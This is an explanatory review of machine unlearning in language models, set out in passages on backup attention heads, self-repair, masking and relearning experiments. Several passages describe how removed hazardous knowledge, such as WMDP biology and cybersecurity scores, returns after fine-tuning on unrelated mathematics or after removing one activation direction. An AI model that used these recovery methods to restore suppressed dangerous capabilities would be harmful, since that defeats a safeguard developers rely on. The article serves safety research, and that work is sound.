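# Removing dangerous capabilities from neural networks that have backup pathways

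## Capabilities, knockouts and backups

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it loses some chosen knowledge or ability and keeps the rest. Developers of large language models would like to use it to remove dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. One obstacle is that a network often has more than one way of doing the same thing, so an ability can survive the loss of the parts that seemed to produce it. Geneticists faced a similar problem in living cells and dealt with it by disabling genes in pairs and triples as well as singly. Their methods offer a way to study how many parts of a network must be removed to eliminate an ability, and how much testing it takes to be sure.

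Copying is a simple example. When a passage repeats, the GPT-2 language models, which OpenAI released in 2019, can predict the second occurrence from the first. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this skill with 128 random tokens (words or word fragments) followed by an exact repeat. A model can't predict random tokens the first time, so any improvement on the repeat comes from copying. Switching off the five parts in each model that showed the clearest copying pattern removed 60.8% of the improvement in GPT-2 small and 4.7% in GPT-2 medium, a larger model of the same design.

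Switching off more parts did disrupt copying in GPT-2 medium. When Wang switched off a wider group of 47, including the five, the model lost 93.4% of its improvement, while switching off random groups of the same size removed about 2%. The five and the other 42 had been backing each other up. With only the 42 off, the model kept about a quarter of its improvement, and it lost most of that quarter when Wang switched off the five too.

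Removing a single part of a model can also fail to remove an ability. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) tested copying in Pythia, a family of open models with published snapshots from many points in training. Where Dong could find a part that the model needed, mostly in small models or early snapshots, removing it left a median of 5% of the copying ability. In the finished models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, removing any single part left accuracy unchanged at 0.95. Dong had to remove up to three parts together to destroy copying in those models.

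### Heads, layers and ablation

The parts in these experiments are attention heads. GPT-2 and Pythia, like nearly all current language models, are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. A head carries information from some of the earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP layer processes each token's position separately, through thousands of simple units. Both read from the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token (768 in GPT-2 small), and add their results to it. At the end of the stack, the model turns the list into a prediction.

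Each part of the network adds its output to the residual stream, so later parts receive only the sum, without any information about which earlier part contributed what. Two heads that write similar outputs to the stream can therefore substitute for each other without any special mechanism.

Copying takes at least two attention heads in sequence. A previous-token head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that an induction head then attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Wang's five parts were the five strongest induction heads in each model.

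Here, a component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off by itself: an attention head, an MLP layer, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that tracks some property of the text). Switching off one component is an ablation, and switching off two or more in the same run is a joint ablation. Ablation does not change the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

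A component can be turned off in three ways. Zero ablation sets its output to zero. Mean ablation substitutes its average output over a body of text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that this lowers the risk of creating activity that never occurs in normal operation. Wang prefers mean ablation for a related reason: later parts of the network have adapted to the component's average output as a constant background, and zeroing removes that background as well as the signal, which makes the component look more important than it is. Activation patching inserts the output that the component produced on some other input, which replaces one specific piece of information with another and leaves the rest of the component's behaviour looking ordinary.

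Zeroing a component and replacing its output with an average often have similar effects. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, cut performance on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zeroing and 36.3% with averages. But sometimes the choice of method changes how many parts appear necessary. In a test of how small models copy numbers out of their own written working, *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) found that zeroing a single head in Google's Gemma lowered performance by 19.4 percentage points. Under mean ablation, the copying depended on Gemma's heads collectively.

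When a component is ablated, later components receive a different input and may change their output in a way that offsets the loss, within the same run and with no training. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that this effect, called self-repair, can make an ablation underestimate what a component was doing. Researchers also rely on ablations to evaluate unlearning. Some protocols block part of the self-repair. Olsson and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern in a normal run, then zeroed one head and held the others to their recorded patterns. This isolates the head's own contribution, but a backup that works by redirecting its attention would not show up.

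### Why developers want knowledge removed

*SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines the ideal unlearned model as one retrained from scratch on the original data without the part it should forget. The goal of unlearning is to make the distance *D*(*p*ᵤ, *p*\*) as small as possible, where *p*ᵤ is the output probabilities of the model after unlearning and *p*\* is those of the ideal model. Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, so practical methods adjust the existing one.

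Much of the original motive for unlearning came from privacy and copyright. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and publishers have sued over articles in training sets. Hazardous knowledge is a harder case because there is often no single document to leave out. A model may have learned a dangerous procedure by combining information from thousands of harmless textbooks and papers, in which case it is unclear what to exclude from the ideal retrained model's training data.

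Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and people keep finding phrasings that get around the refusals. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that aim only to suppress its effect on the output, and they suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful material. That is reasonable while the developer runs the model on its own computers and controls its inputs and outputs. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to undo the suppression by finding and disabling the suppressor, or by training the model a little further. Masking means hiding a capability by adding something that suppresses it, while the parts that carry it remain.

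Masking and redundancy can both allow a supposedly lost ability to return, and they can look identical from outside the model. Under masking, the primary pathway (the components that carry the behaviour in the undamaged model) is still intact. Under redundancy, the primary pathway may be gone, but the ability returns through a backup pathway, a set of components that can carry the behaviour without the primary. Damaging the primary pathway more thoroughly would fix masking but would not remove a backup.

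### Genes that a cell can do without

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for making some product, usually a protein. To find out what a gene does, biologists disable it, which is called a knockout, and watch what goes wrong. They usually measure the effect by the altered organism's fitness, meaning how well it survives and reproduces. For a single-celled organism such as yeast, the growth rate of a colony is a good stand-in for fitness.

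Many knockouts have no visible effect, but this doesn't mean the gene is useless. The organism may need it only under stresses that were absent in the laboratory, such as heat, hunger or poison. Or a second gene may do the same job, so the cell needs only one of the two. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (Towlson and Barabási, 2019) describes synthetic lethality, the death of a cell or organism after the joint loss of genes that it could survive losing one at a time, and applies the idea to the neurons of a small worm. It uses the worm's wiring to predict 58 pairs and 46 triplets of neurons whose joint removal would weaken muscle control, though these predictions come from calculations, not surgery. Yeast geneticists have tested millions of gene pairs.

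Olsson and colleagues called zeroing an attention head in a neural network "loosely similar" to a genetic knockout, because in both cases the effect of a removal gives information about function. The similarity is indeed loose, since a yeast strain can adjust to a missing gene over many generations, while an ablated network gets a single run with fixed weights. A cell's death is also much harder to dispute as an endpoint than a lower score on a test that somebody chose. But in both cases, a part can matter even if removing it alone does no harm. Olsson and colleagues warned that if two heads do something similar, ablating them one at a time may hide the importance of each.

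Counterparts of synthetic lethal pairs are easy to find in neural networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small classifier that could still recognize certain classes after losing either of two units, but not after losing both. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes another small network, in which one head could solve the task with 98% accuracy when every other head in its layer was off. Removing that head from the intact network lowered accuracy by 1%, because the weaker heads together compensated for its loss.

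Wang's figures for GPT-2 small contain a larger example. Removing the main previous-token head alone reduced the copying improvement by 1.9%. Removing a set of 24 other heads, none of them among the five induction heads, reduced it by 13.5%. These losses add up to 15.4%, but removing all 25 heads together reduced the improvement by 72.9%. The gap between the effect of a joint removal and the effect predicted from smaller removals is called an interaction, and here it accounts for most of the damage.

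Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone can put the backups last. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) discovered by knocking out the main heads for that task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that these eight rank near the bottom in importance when each is removed alone from the intact model, but near the top when the main heads are already off.

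### Three meanings of "gone"

To say that a capability is gone can mean at least three things, and a model may satisfy one without the others.

1. **Behaviour.** The model no longer shows the ability on the inputs that testers try.
2. **Internal recovery.** No intervention inside the model brings the ability back, whether by switching a component on or off or by changing what it writes into the stream.
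3. **Relearning.** Further training restores the ability no faster than it would create it in a model that never had it.

With 47 attention heads turned off, GPT-2 medium comes close to meeting the behavioural standard for copying. It fails the internal standard because the heads are still there, and anyone with the weights can turn them back on. Permanently deleting the heads would prevent that, but the remaining heads might still learn to copy quickly by using what the rest of the network already provides.

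Ren and colleagues' definition is behavioural because it compares output probabilities. Two networks can produce identical outputs but work differently internally, so a model that matched the ideal model on every possible input could still have the knowledge in its weights, and a little training might revive it.

Under both of the stricter standards, the test itself can supply the ability it is meant to detect. Copying activity from the original model into the unlearned one may carry the answer in with it, so only interventions that add no such knowledge count as evidence. Relearning tests, which check how much of an ability returns after a little further training, have a similar problem because any capable model can learn what its training examples contain. A quick recovery means little until researchers compare it with the progress of a model that started without the knowledge, and finding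 such a model is also difficult.

### Two numbers

The first number is the fewest components someone must remove at once to abolish a capability. Suppose a capability can run through component A and then B, or through C alone. Removing A and B leaves the capability intact, because C remains. Removing C along with either A or B abolishes it. The pairs A and C, and B and C, are therefore minimal cut sets, meaning that removing the whole set abolishes the capability but removing only part of it does not. The first number is the size of the smallest such set. A developer who does not know which set that is may have to remove many more components.

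Existing figures for this number are hard to compare. Removing Wang's 47 heads from GPT-2 medium eliminated 93.4% of the improvement. If that counts as abolition, 47 is an upper limit for that model, and a much smaller group might do as well. Dong searched for the smallest group that worked and found three heads, whereas Wang's five were the heads that looked most like copiers. The models and the measures differed too. Redundancy also varies widely between models of the same general kind. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures, and removed the heads that favour remembered facts over what the picture shows. In PaliGemma 3B, a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed did not change when any single head was removed alone.

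The second number is how many tests it takes to establish the first. One successful joint ablation proves that removing a particular set of three heads is enough to remove the capability. Proving that no pair is enough requires testing every pair, unless something known about the network rules out most of them in advance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, not counting combinations that include MLP layers or features.

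Each test also takes compute. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads, each on 10,000 examples, but only on their small models. They estimated that the compute needed to ablate every head once grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model a thousand times larger would therefore need about ten thousand times as much compute, and testing pairs of heads would add to that. No one appears to have published a full screen of pairs or triples on a model that had supposedly unlearned a dangerous capability.

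## How a network makes up for a missing part

When a component is ablated, later components read a changed residual stream and may write something different to it. Self-repair occurs if this difference pushes the prediction back towards the original answer, which offsets part of the damage before it reaches the output.

Researchers measure the repair using two quantities, a component's direct effect and its total effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, or logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The direct effect is the part of a token's logit that comes straight from the component's output, which researchers can calculate because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the component and let the consequences run through the rest of the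 network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Their example is a head that adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Ablating it takes away that 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The rest of the network has made good the other 0.3.

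A network can also have passive redundancy, which means it still gives the right answer after losing a component even though no other component changes its output. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the right answer leads the next candidate by 3. If either head is removed, the right answer still leads by 1. To distinguish this from self-repair, a researcher can ablate a component and fix the outputs of later components at their values from a normal run. This prevents self-repair but leaves passive redundancy in place.

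### Choosing between Mary and John

The best-studied case of self-repair is the way GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this skill to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads, which work roughly in this order:

1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, active at the second "John", register that the name has occurred before and where.
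2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from "John".
3. Three name-mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, also attend to the right name but lower its logit. The intact model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of sentences.

Switching off all three name movers shrank the difference between the two names' logits by only 5%, because the eight known backup heads, called backup name movers, compensated for much of the loss. The number eight is somewhat arbitrary, since it depends on a cut-off for the size of a head's effect on the damaged model's output. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

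*Conditional Co-Ablation* (July 2026) measures this hand-off. On its test sentences, the correct name led by 2.57 logits in the intact model and by 2.29 after the three name movers were removed. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The initial 0.57 was passive redundancy, since the backups already supplied it before the removal, and the additional 1.11 was self-repair.

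The backups gradually contributed more as the experimenters removed more of the name movers, while the contribution of randomly chosen heads stayed flat. The increase also depended on which heads were missing, since removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not bring out the same backups.

With the name movers gone, holding the backups to their normal outputs reduced the lead by a further 0.57 logits, which confirms that their extra contribution mattered. But 0.57 is about half of the 1.11 logits the backups had added, so other parts of the network apparently offset some of this second loss too.

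### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea that self-repair is a general property of language models. The researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts that end where a fact should follow, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They then ablated whole layers, one at a time, by replacing each layer's outputs with those it produced on 15 other prompts.

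McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the original answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP layers, which lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token in a normal run, lowered it less after the ablation.

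A small model of their own shows why an ablation can give such a misleading result. Let a component *x* pass on an input *u*, so that *x* = *u*, and let the output be *y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* is the response of a later component. There are two ways to make *y* indifferent to the loss of *x*:

- **Erasure:** *f* = −*x*. The later component always cancels the earlier one, and *y* is 0 with or without it.
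- **Self-repair:** *f* = 0 while *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise. The later component supplies the signal only when it is missing, and *y* is always *u*.

Ablating *x* has no effect on *y* in either case. Under erasure, *x* contributes nothing to the final answer, while under self-repair it normally produces that answer.

In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, the attention and MLP responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The repair followed the damage most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the damage explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers changed. Almost all of the response at that depth came from MLP layers that erased less of the logit than usual. Attention layers that took over the missing layer's work played a large part only at earlier depths.

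These measurements cover only each layer's direct effect on the final answer. A later attention layer might replace that effect without replacing the information that other layers would have drawn from the missing layer. McGrath and colleagues point out that settling this would require ablating several layers together.

### Suppression and rescaling

A suppressor can look like a backup. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. By the definition above, the network has repaired 0.7, even though no component has taken over the head's job.

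The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of a word from earlier in the text when earlier components favour repeating it. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that this mechanism explains 76.9% of one such head's effect on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components favour "love". The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the name task, ablating the name movers leaves less of a prediction to suppress, so the negative heads suppress less. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair among later heads to the two negative heads. The backup heads use a different mechanism, since they had little negative effect to reduce.

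Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside such special tasks. They ablated the heads of Pythia-1B one at a time on a million tokens of its training text, substituting outputs from unrelated passages, and did the same in other models. Ablating many of the later heads triggered self-repair. Part of it came from individual MLP neurons that had cancelled some of a head's contribution and cancelled less once the head was ablated. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, the single most helpful neuron made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

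The neurons that help with the repair vary with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. Many other neurons also shifted a little, in directions that partly cancelled. So it would be hard to make one list of neurons whose removal blocks this kind of repair on every prompt.

Some repair needs no responding component at all. Just before the model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, so whatever is left counts for more. If *S* is the size before the ablation and *S*′ the size after it, ablating a head in the last layer changes the correct token's logit by

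Δlogit = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) · logit + (*S*/*S*′) · ΔDE

In an illustrative case, the correct token has a logit of 15, the removed head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the stream shrinks enough to make *S*/*S*′ equal 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. More than half of the damage is offset, although no other head or neuron changed its output.

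Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average. For one head in Pythia-160M, the effect of rescaling also depended on the ablation method. It helped repair on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on every token when they set the output to zero.

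Self-repair on ordinary text was also incomplete and erratic. Ablating a repaired head usually still caused a small loss. The amount of repair for the same head varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution and improved the prediction. For some heads, the loss was not clearly related to the direct effect. An average can therefore hide prompts on which removing a head does almost nothing, and those prompts should most concern a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability.

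### Do backups switch on?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) disputes the usual description of self-repair, in which an inactive component becomes active when another fails. The study asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer.

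Deleting those neurons would have given only a before and an after. The experimenters varied the neurons' signal by degrees instead, on a scale written λ. At λ = 1 the signal has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite verdict. A component that waits for a failure should stay level for a while and then jump. The later components mostly followed a straight line:

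*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here *E* is a component's contribution to the right verdict, "own" is the part of *E* that does not depend on the signal, and γ is the slope of *E* with respect to the signal. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes the right verdict more when the signal is strong and less as the signal weakens. When the experimenters reversed the signal far enough, some counterweights began to support the right verdict.

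The researchers fitted the lines at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and the lines predicted the response fairly well at the half-steps. They also tried the method on GPT-2 small's name circuit. Seven of the ten heads they could reach followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

This account fits the gradual rise of the backup name movers better than a switch does, but the evidence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers chose the 81 units because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and they tested one kind of question. A smooth response at five points also doesn't rule out gentle curves. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's rough figure for ordinary text, but the two studies disturbed the models in very different ways.

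If the straight-line relationship holds more widely, backups would be easier to predict, because the link between the two components exists before anyone removes anything. In the four models, a measure calculated from the weights alone indicated fairly well how strong each link was, but not its direction.

### Repair in larger models

Most of the detailed work on self-repair used small models, and the newest measurements suggest that its results may not carry over. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. All six had learned from the same text in the same order. The researchers gave them the Mary-and-John task and ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to cause a direct loss of about 0.8 logits in each model. They then measured how much of the loss reached the output:

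loss at the output = direct loss − released suppression − backup response − rescaling

The backup response is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers. In a further test, Gupta and colleagues froze the most responsive heads at their normal outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct loss (logits) | Loss at the output | Added loss with backups frozen | Backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
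| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 9 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.38 | 14 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 19 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 32 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 34 |

The three smaller models recovered completely and ended with a slightly larger lead for the right name. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered about a third of the loss. One reason is that its suppressing heads normally subtracted only 0.2 logits, compared with about 1.1 in the smallest model, and a head that only stops subtracting can restore no more than it was taking away.

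The largest model still had backups. Freezing 34 of its heads added 0.30 logits of loss, even though the net response of all its remaining heads, excluding the suppressors, was only 0.07. Some heads may have been helping while others pushed the opposite way, a possibility that Gupta and colleagues leave to future work. To cover 90% of the helpful response, they needed one head in the 1-billion model and 34 in the 12-billion model. A model with weaker overall repair can therefore have a backup that is spread over more parts and harder to remove.

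This series of models can't establish a general rule about size, because it has only one trained model at each size and the jump between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters could reflect something particular to those models. A second family, OPT, showed a trend in the same direction when the researchers damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights at low precision. The share of the damage that reached the output was 41% in the model with 125 million parameters and 98% in the one with 6.7 billion.

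How much a network repairs seems to depend on the task and the kind of damage at least as much as on size. The Chinchilla model has about as many parameters as the 6.9-billion Pythia model, but it restored about 70% of its loss in its middle layers, while Pythia repaired about a third. Chinchilla was tested on recalling facts after whole layers were removed, whereas Pythia had to pick a name from the sentence after losing only selected heads.

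### Why training might produce backups

Nobody ablates a model's heads in ordinary use, so the ability to survive ablation looks like wasted capacity. *Interpretability in the Wild* offered the first explanation, which was that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step and so trains the network not to depend on any one part. Dropout may have encouraged backups in GPT-2, but self-repair does not require it. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in other models trained without it.

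McGrath and colleagues suggested instead that training itself acts as a natural form of dropout. Each training step changes all the weights a little, and a change might occasionally break a component. The break would do less harm if the network had a backup for that component. McGrath and colleagues call this explanation conjecture, and testing it would require experiments during training.

Much self-repair may be a by-product of features that are useful for other reasons. LayerNorm is part of the network's design and was not added to replace lost heads. Copy suppression lowers the model's error on ordinary text by preventing inappropriate repetition. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the suppression they measured may develop to correct an overshoot. In the middle layers of the smaller Pythia models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value and then fell. The overshoot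 and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers only observed them and did not test the link by intervening.

Correction of this kind is common in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Weakening a layer would therefore weaken the correction too, which would look like self-repair. Models learn this behavior during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training, had appeared by 21%, and then grew stronger. But GPT-2 doesn't show this behavior, so it can't explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

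Rushing and Nanda favour a broader idea, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a provisional answer and many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name is needed. The first suitable head would supply the name and cancel the signal. If that head were missing, the signal would remain, and a later head with the same function would supply the name instead.

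Some of their evidence supports this. When they fed the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. They also found that some heads contributed less when their own output was added to their input, as one would expect if the output contains a sign that the work is complete.

One argument against the hypothesis is that some skills depend on long chains of specialised heads that later layers could hardly repeat. Rushing and Nanda also had the impression, which they did not test systematically, that previous-token heads and induction heads do not self-repair. If they are right, the 47 heads that support copying in GPT-2 medium may back each other up passively, by doing overlapping work all the time.

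None of these explanations requires exact duplicates. *Interpretability in the Wild* notes that training is unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, and that overlap is more likely on one narrow task than across everything a model has learned. The backup name movers fit this description. They differ from one another in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda saw them copying names on more general text with every name mover in place. A component that backs up one ability may therefore be regularly used for another, so a developer who removes it to close off a backup pathway may damage an ability the model was supposed to keep.

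## Whether backup pathways explain why unlearning fails

Most unlearning methods train the model further with a different goal, and developers rarely remove a capability by switching off (ablating) attention heads. This training adjusts every component that helps produce the unwanted answer, including any backup that is active during training, whereas ablation affects only the chosen components.

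### What the methods change

Most methods use two collections of text. The forget set contains the knowledge to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep. Ordinary training changes the weights so that the training text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set by lowering the average of log π(*x*), where π(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the push to lower the probability doesn't weaken as the text becomes less probable, and a long run can ruin the model. A common variant, gradient difference, trains normally on the retain set at the same time to limit the damage.

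Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give its loss as

*L* = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log *r*), with *r* = π(*x*)/π₀(*x*)

where π₀(*x*) is the text's probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. Differentiating this loss shows that NPO pushes on a text 2*r*ᵝ/(1 + *r*ᵝ) times as hard as gradient ascent. At the start *r* is 1, and the two methods push equally. With β = 1, NPO pushes only about 2% as hard once the text has become a hundred times less probable. The training more or less stops when the output has changed enough, whatever is still in the weights.

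Refusal training also works on the output. It trains the model to give answers such as "I don't know" to questions about the forgotten subject.

Other methods scramble the model's internal activity. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the activity *h* at each token of a forget text towards a random vector by reducing ‖*h* − *c*·*u*‖², where *u* is the random vector and *c* sets its length. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the subject. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) uses a related loss called MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original direction.

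Pruning deletes components permanently, so it comes closest to a gene knockout. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) ablated each neuron of a small network in turn, measured how much the loss changed on a task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect. They aimed to remove the unwanted skills along with those neurons.

### Scores fall, then recover

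Right after unlearning, a model usually does badly on questions about the forgotten material, but further training can reverse much of this. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open model, and reduced its accuracy on the text it was meant to forget from 78.9% to 60.3%. Brief training on the same text restored accuracy to 76.9%, though some of that recovery could be new learning.

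A better design splits the facts to be unlearned into two groups that share little information. Testers unlearn both groups, then train the model on one and test it on the other, so the training examples do not contain the answers. Xiao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B and the cybersecurity part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on one group then raised accuracy on the other to 54.6%.

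Training on unrelated material can restore a model's score after unlearning. A version of Llama-3-8B treated with RMU to remove hazardous biology knowledge scored 28.1% on WMDP's biology questions. Training it on school mathematics problems raised the score to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its general knowledge score fell slightly. Mathematics problems contain no information about pathogens, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to pick the right answers.

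However, a model can pick the right answer without knowing it. Removing one direction from these models' internal activity also restores their scores. On questions whose answers changed after this removal, only 40% of the RMU version's written explanations, and 47% of those from a variant of RMU, looked like real recovery, with reasoning that supported the right answer. The rest contradicted the answer or did not support it. Unlearning itself caused some of this incoherence, since only about 60% of explanations held up even on questions the models had answered correctly all along. The samples were small, but the recovered scores clearly overstate how much knowledge was recovered.

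A rising score can also reflect a repair of the model's general abilities. In the version treated with gradient difference, the mathematics training raised the biology score by 28 percentage points, but it also raised the general knowledge score by 30 points, from the level of guessing.

Some forgetting lasts, but the model can lose nearly everything else too. Xu and colleagues also gave Yi-6B 100 removal requests in succession. With small changes to the weights at each step, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on the forget text to 16.8%, and relearning raised it to 80.8%. With steps ten times larger, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%, but accuracy on the text that the model should have kept also stayed at 1.8%.

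### What each explanation predicts

A working backup pathway cannot by itself explain why a score falls after unlearning and recovers with further training. If the backup could still supply the answer right after unlearning, the score would not have fallen. The backup must be too weak to produce the answer, or blocked, until further training strengthens or unblocks it. Suppose the right answer needs 3 logits to outscore the alternatives, the primary pathway supplies 4 and a backup supplies 2. Unlearning that destroys the primary pathway leaves the answer 1 logit short, and a little training could add that to the backup.

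There are at least four other explanations, and several could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What survives unlearning | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copies | A backup pathway that is weak or poorly connected | Facts with more copies are harder to remove, and different components carry the recovered answer |
| Masking | The primary pathway, with a suppressor added | Disabling the suppressor restores the answer without teaching it |
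| Training tied to wording | Whatever produces the answer to other kinds of question | Scores fall mainly on questions that resemble the training examples |
| Changes in dominant directions | Details of the representation that vary little from text to text | Further training reverses the large, common changes first |
| Damage to shared concepts | The fact itself, without the general concepts needed to use it | Other facts suffer too, and training on them repairs the damage |

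### Neurons that learn to suppress

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for masking neuron by neuron. They multiplied each neuron's activity *h* by the slope of the answer's probability *P* with respect to that activity:

*A* = *h* · ∂*P*/∂*h*

A neuron with a positive *A* supports the answer, and one with a negative *A* opposes it. If unlearning erased a fact, the supporting neurons would lose their influence. With most of the methods Yang and colleagues tried, opposition grew more than support shrank, and much of the original support remained.

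The researchers then added a penalty to gradient difference that discouraged any growth in opposition. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 91.9% of questions about a set of famous people. Unlearning reduced this to 0% with or without the penalty. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model unlearned without the penalty correctly answered 48.1% of the remaining questions, while the model unlearned with it correctly answered 14.8%. This is good evidence for masking, because recovery changed when the researchers changed the amount of suppression.

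Yang and colleagues' results with unrelated training are less convincing. After 1,000 examples of ordinary instructions, the unlearned versions of Llama scored between 13% and 33%, and they treat 33% as the level of random guessing. Qwen-2.5-3B, unlearned with gradient ascent, recovered much more clearly, to 63.6%.

The direction-removal test on Llama-3-8B also suggests masking. Removing the direction raised the RMU version's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9%, while removing random directions had no significant effect. Removing a direction can't teach the model biology, so much of the knowledge must still have been there in usable form. The masking was apparently separate from the model's ordinary refusals, because removing the direction responsible for refusals cut the RMU version's refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered none of its lost biology score.

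None of this rules out backup pathways. Yang and colleagues' measure adds up the neurons that support an answer but doesn't distinguish one pathway from several. The support that remains after unlearning could come from the primary pathway, a backup or both.

### "Redundant information" is something else

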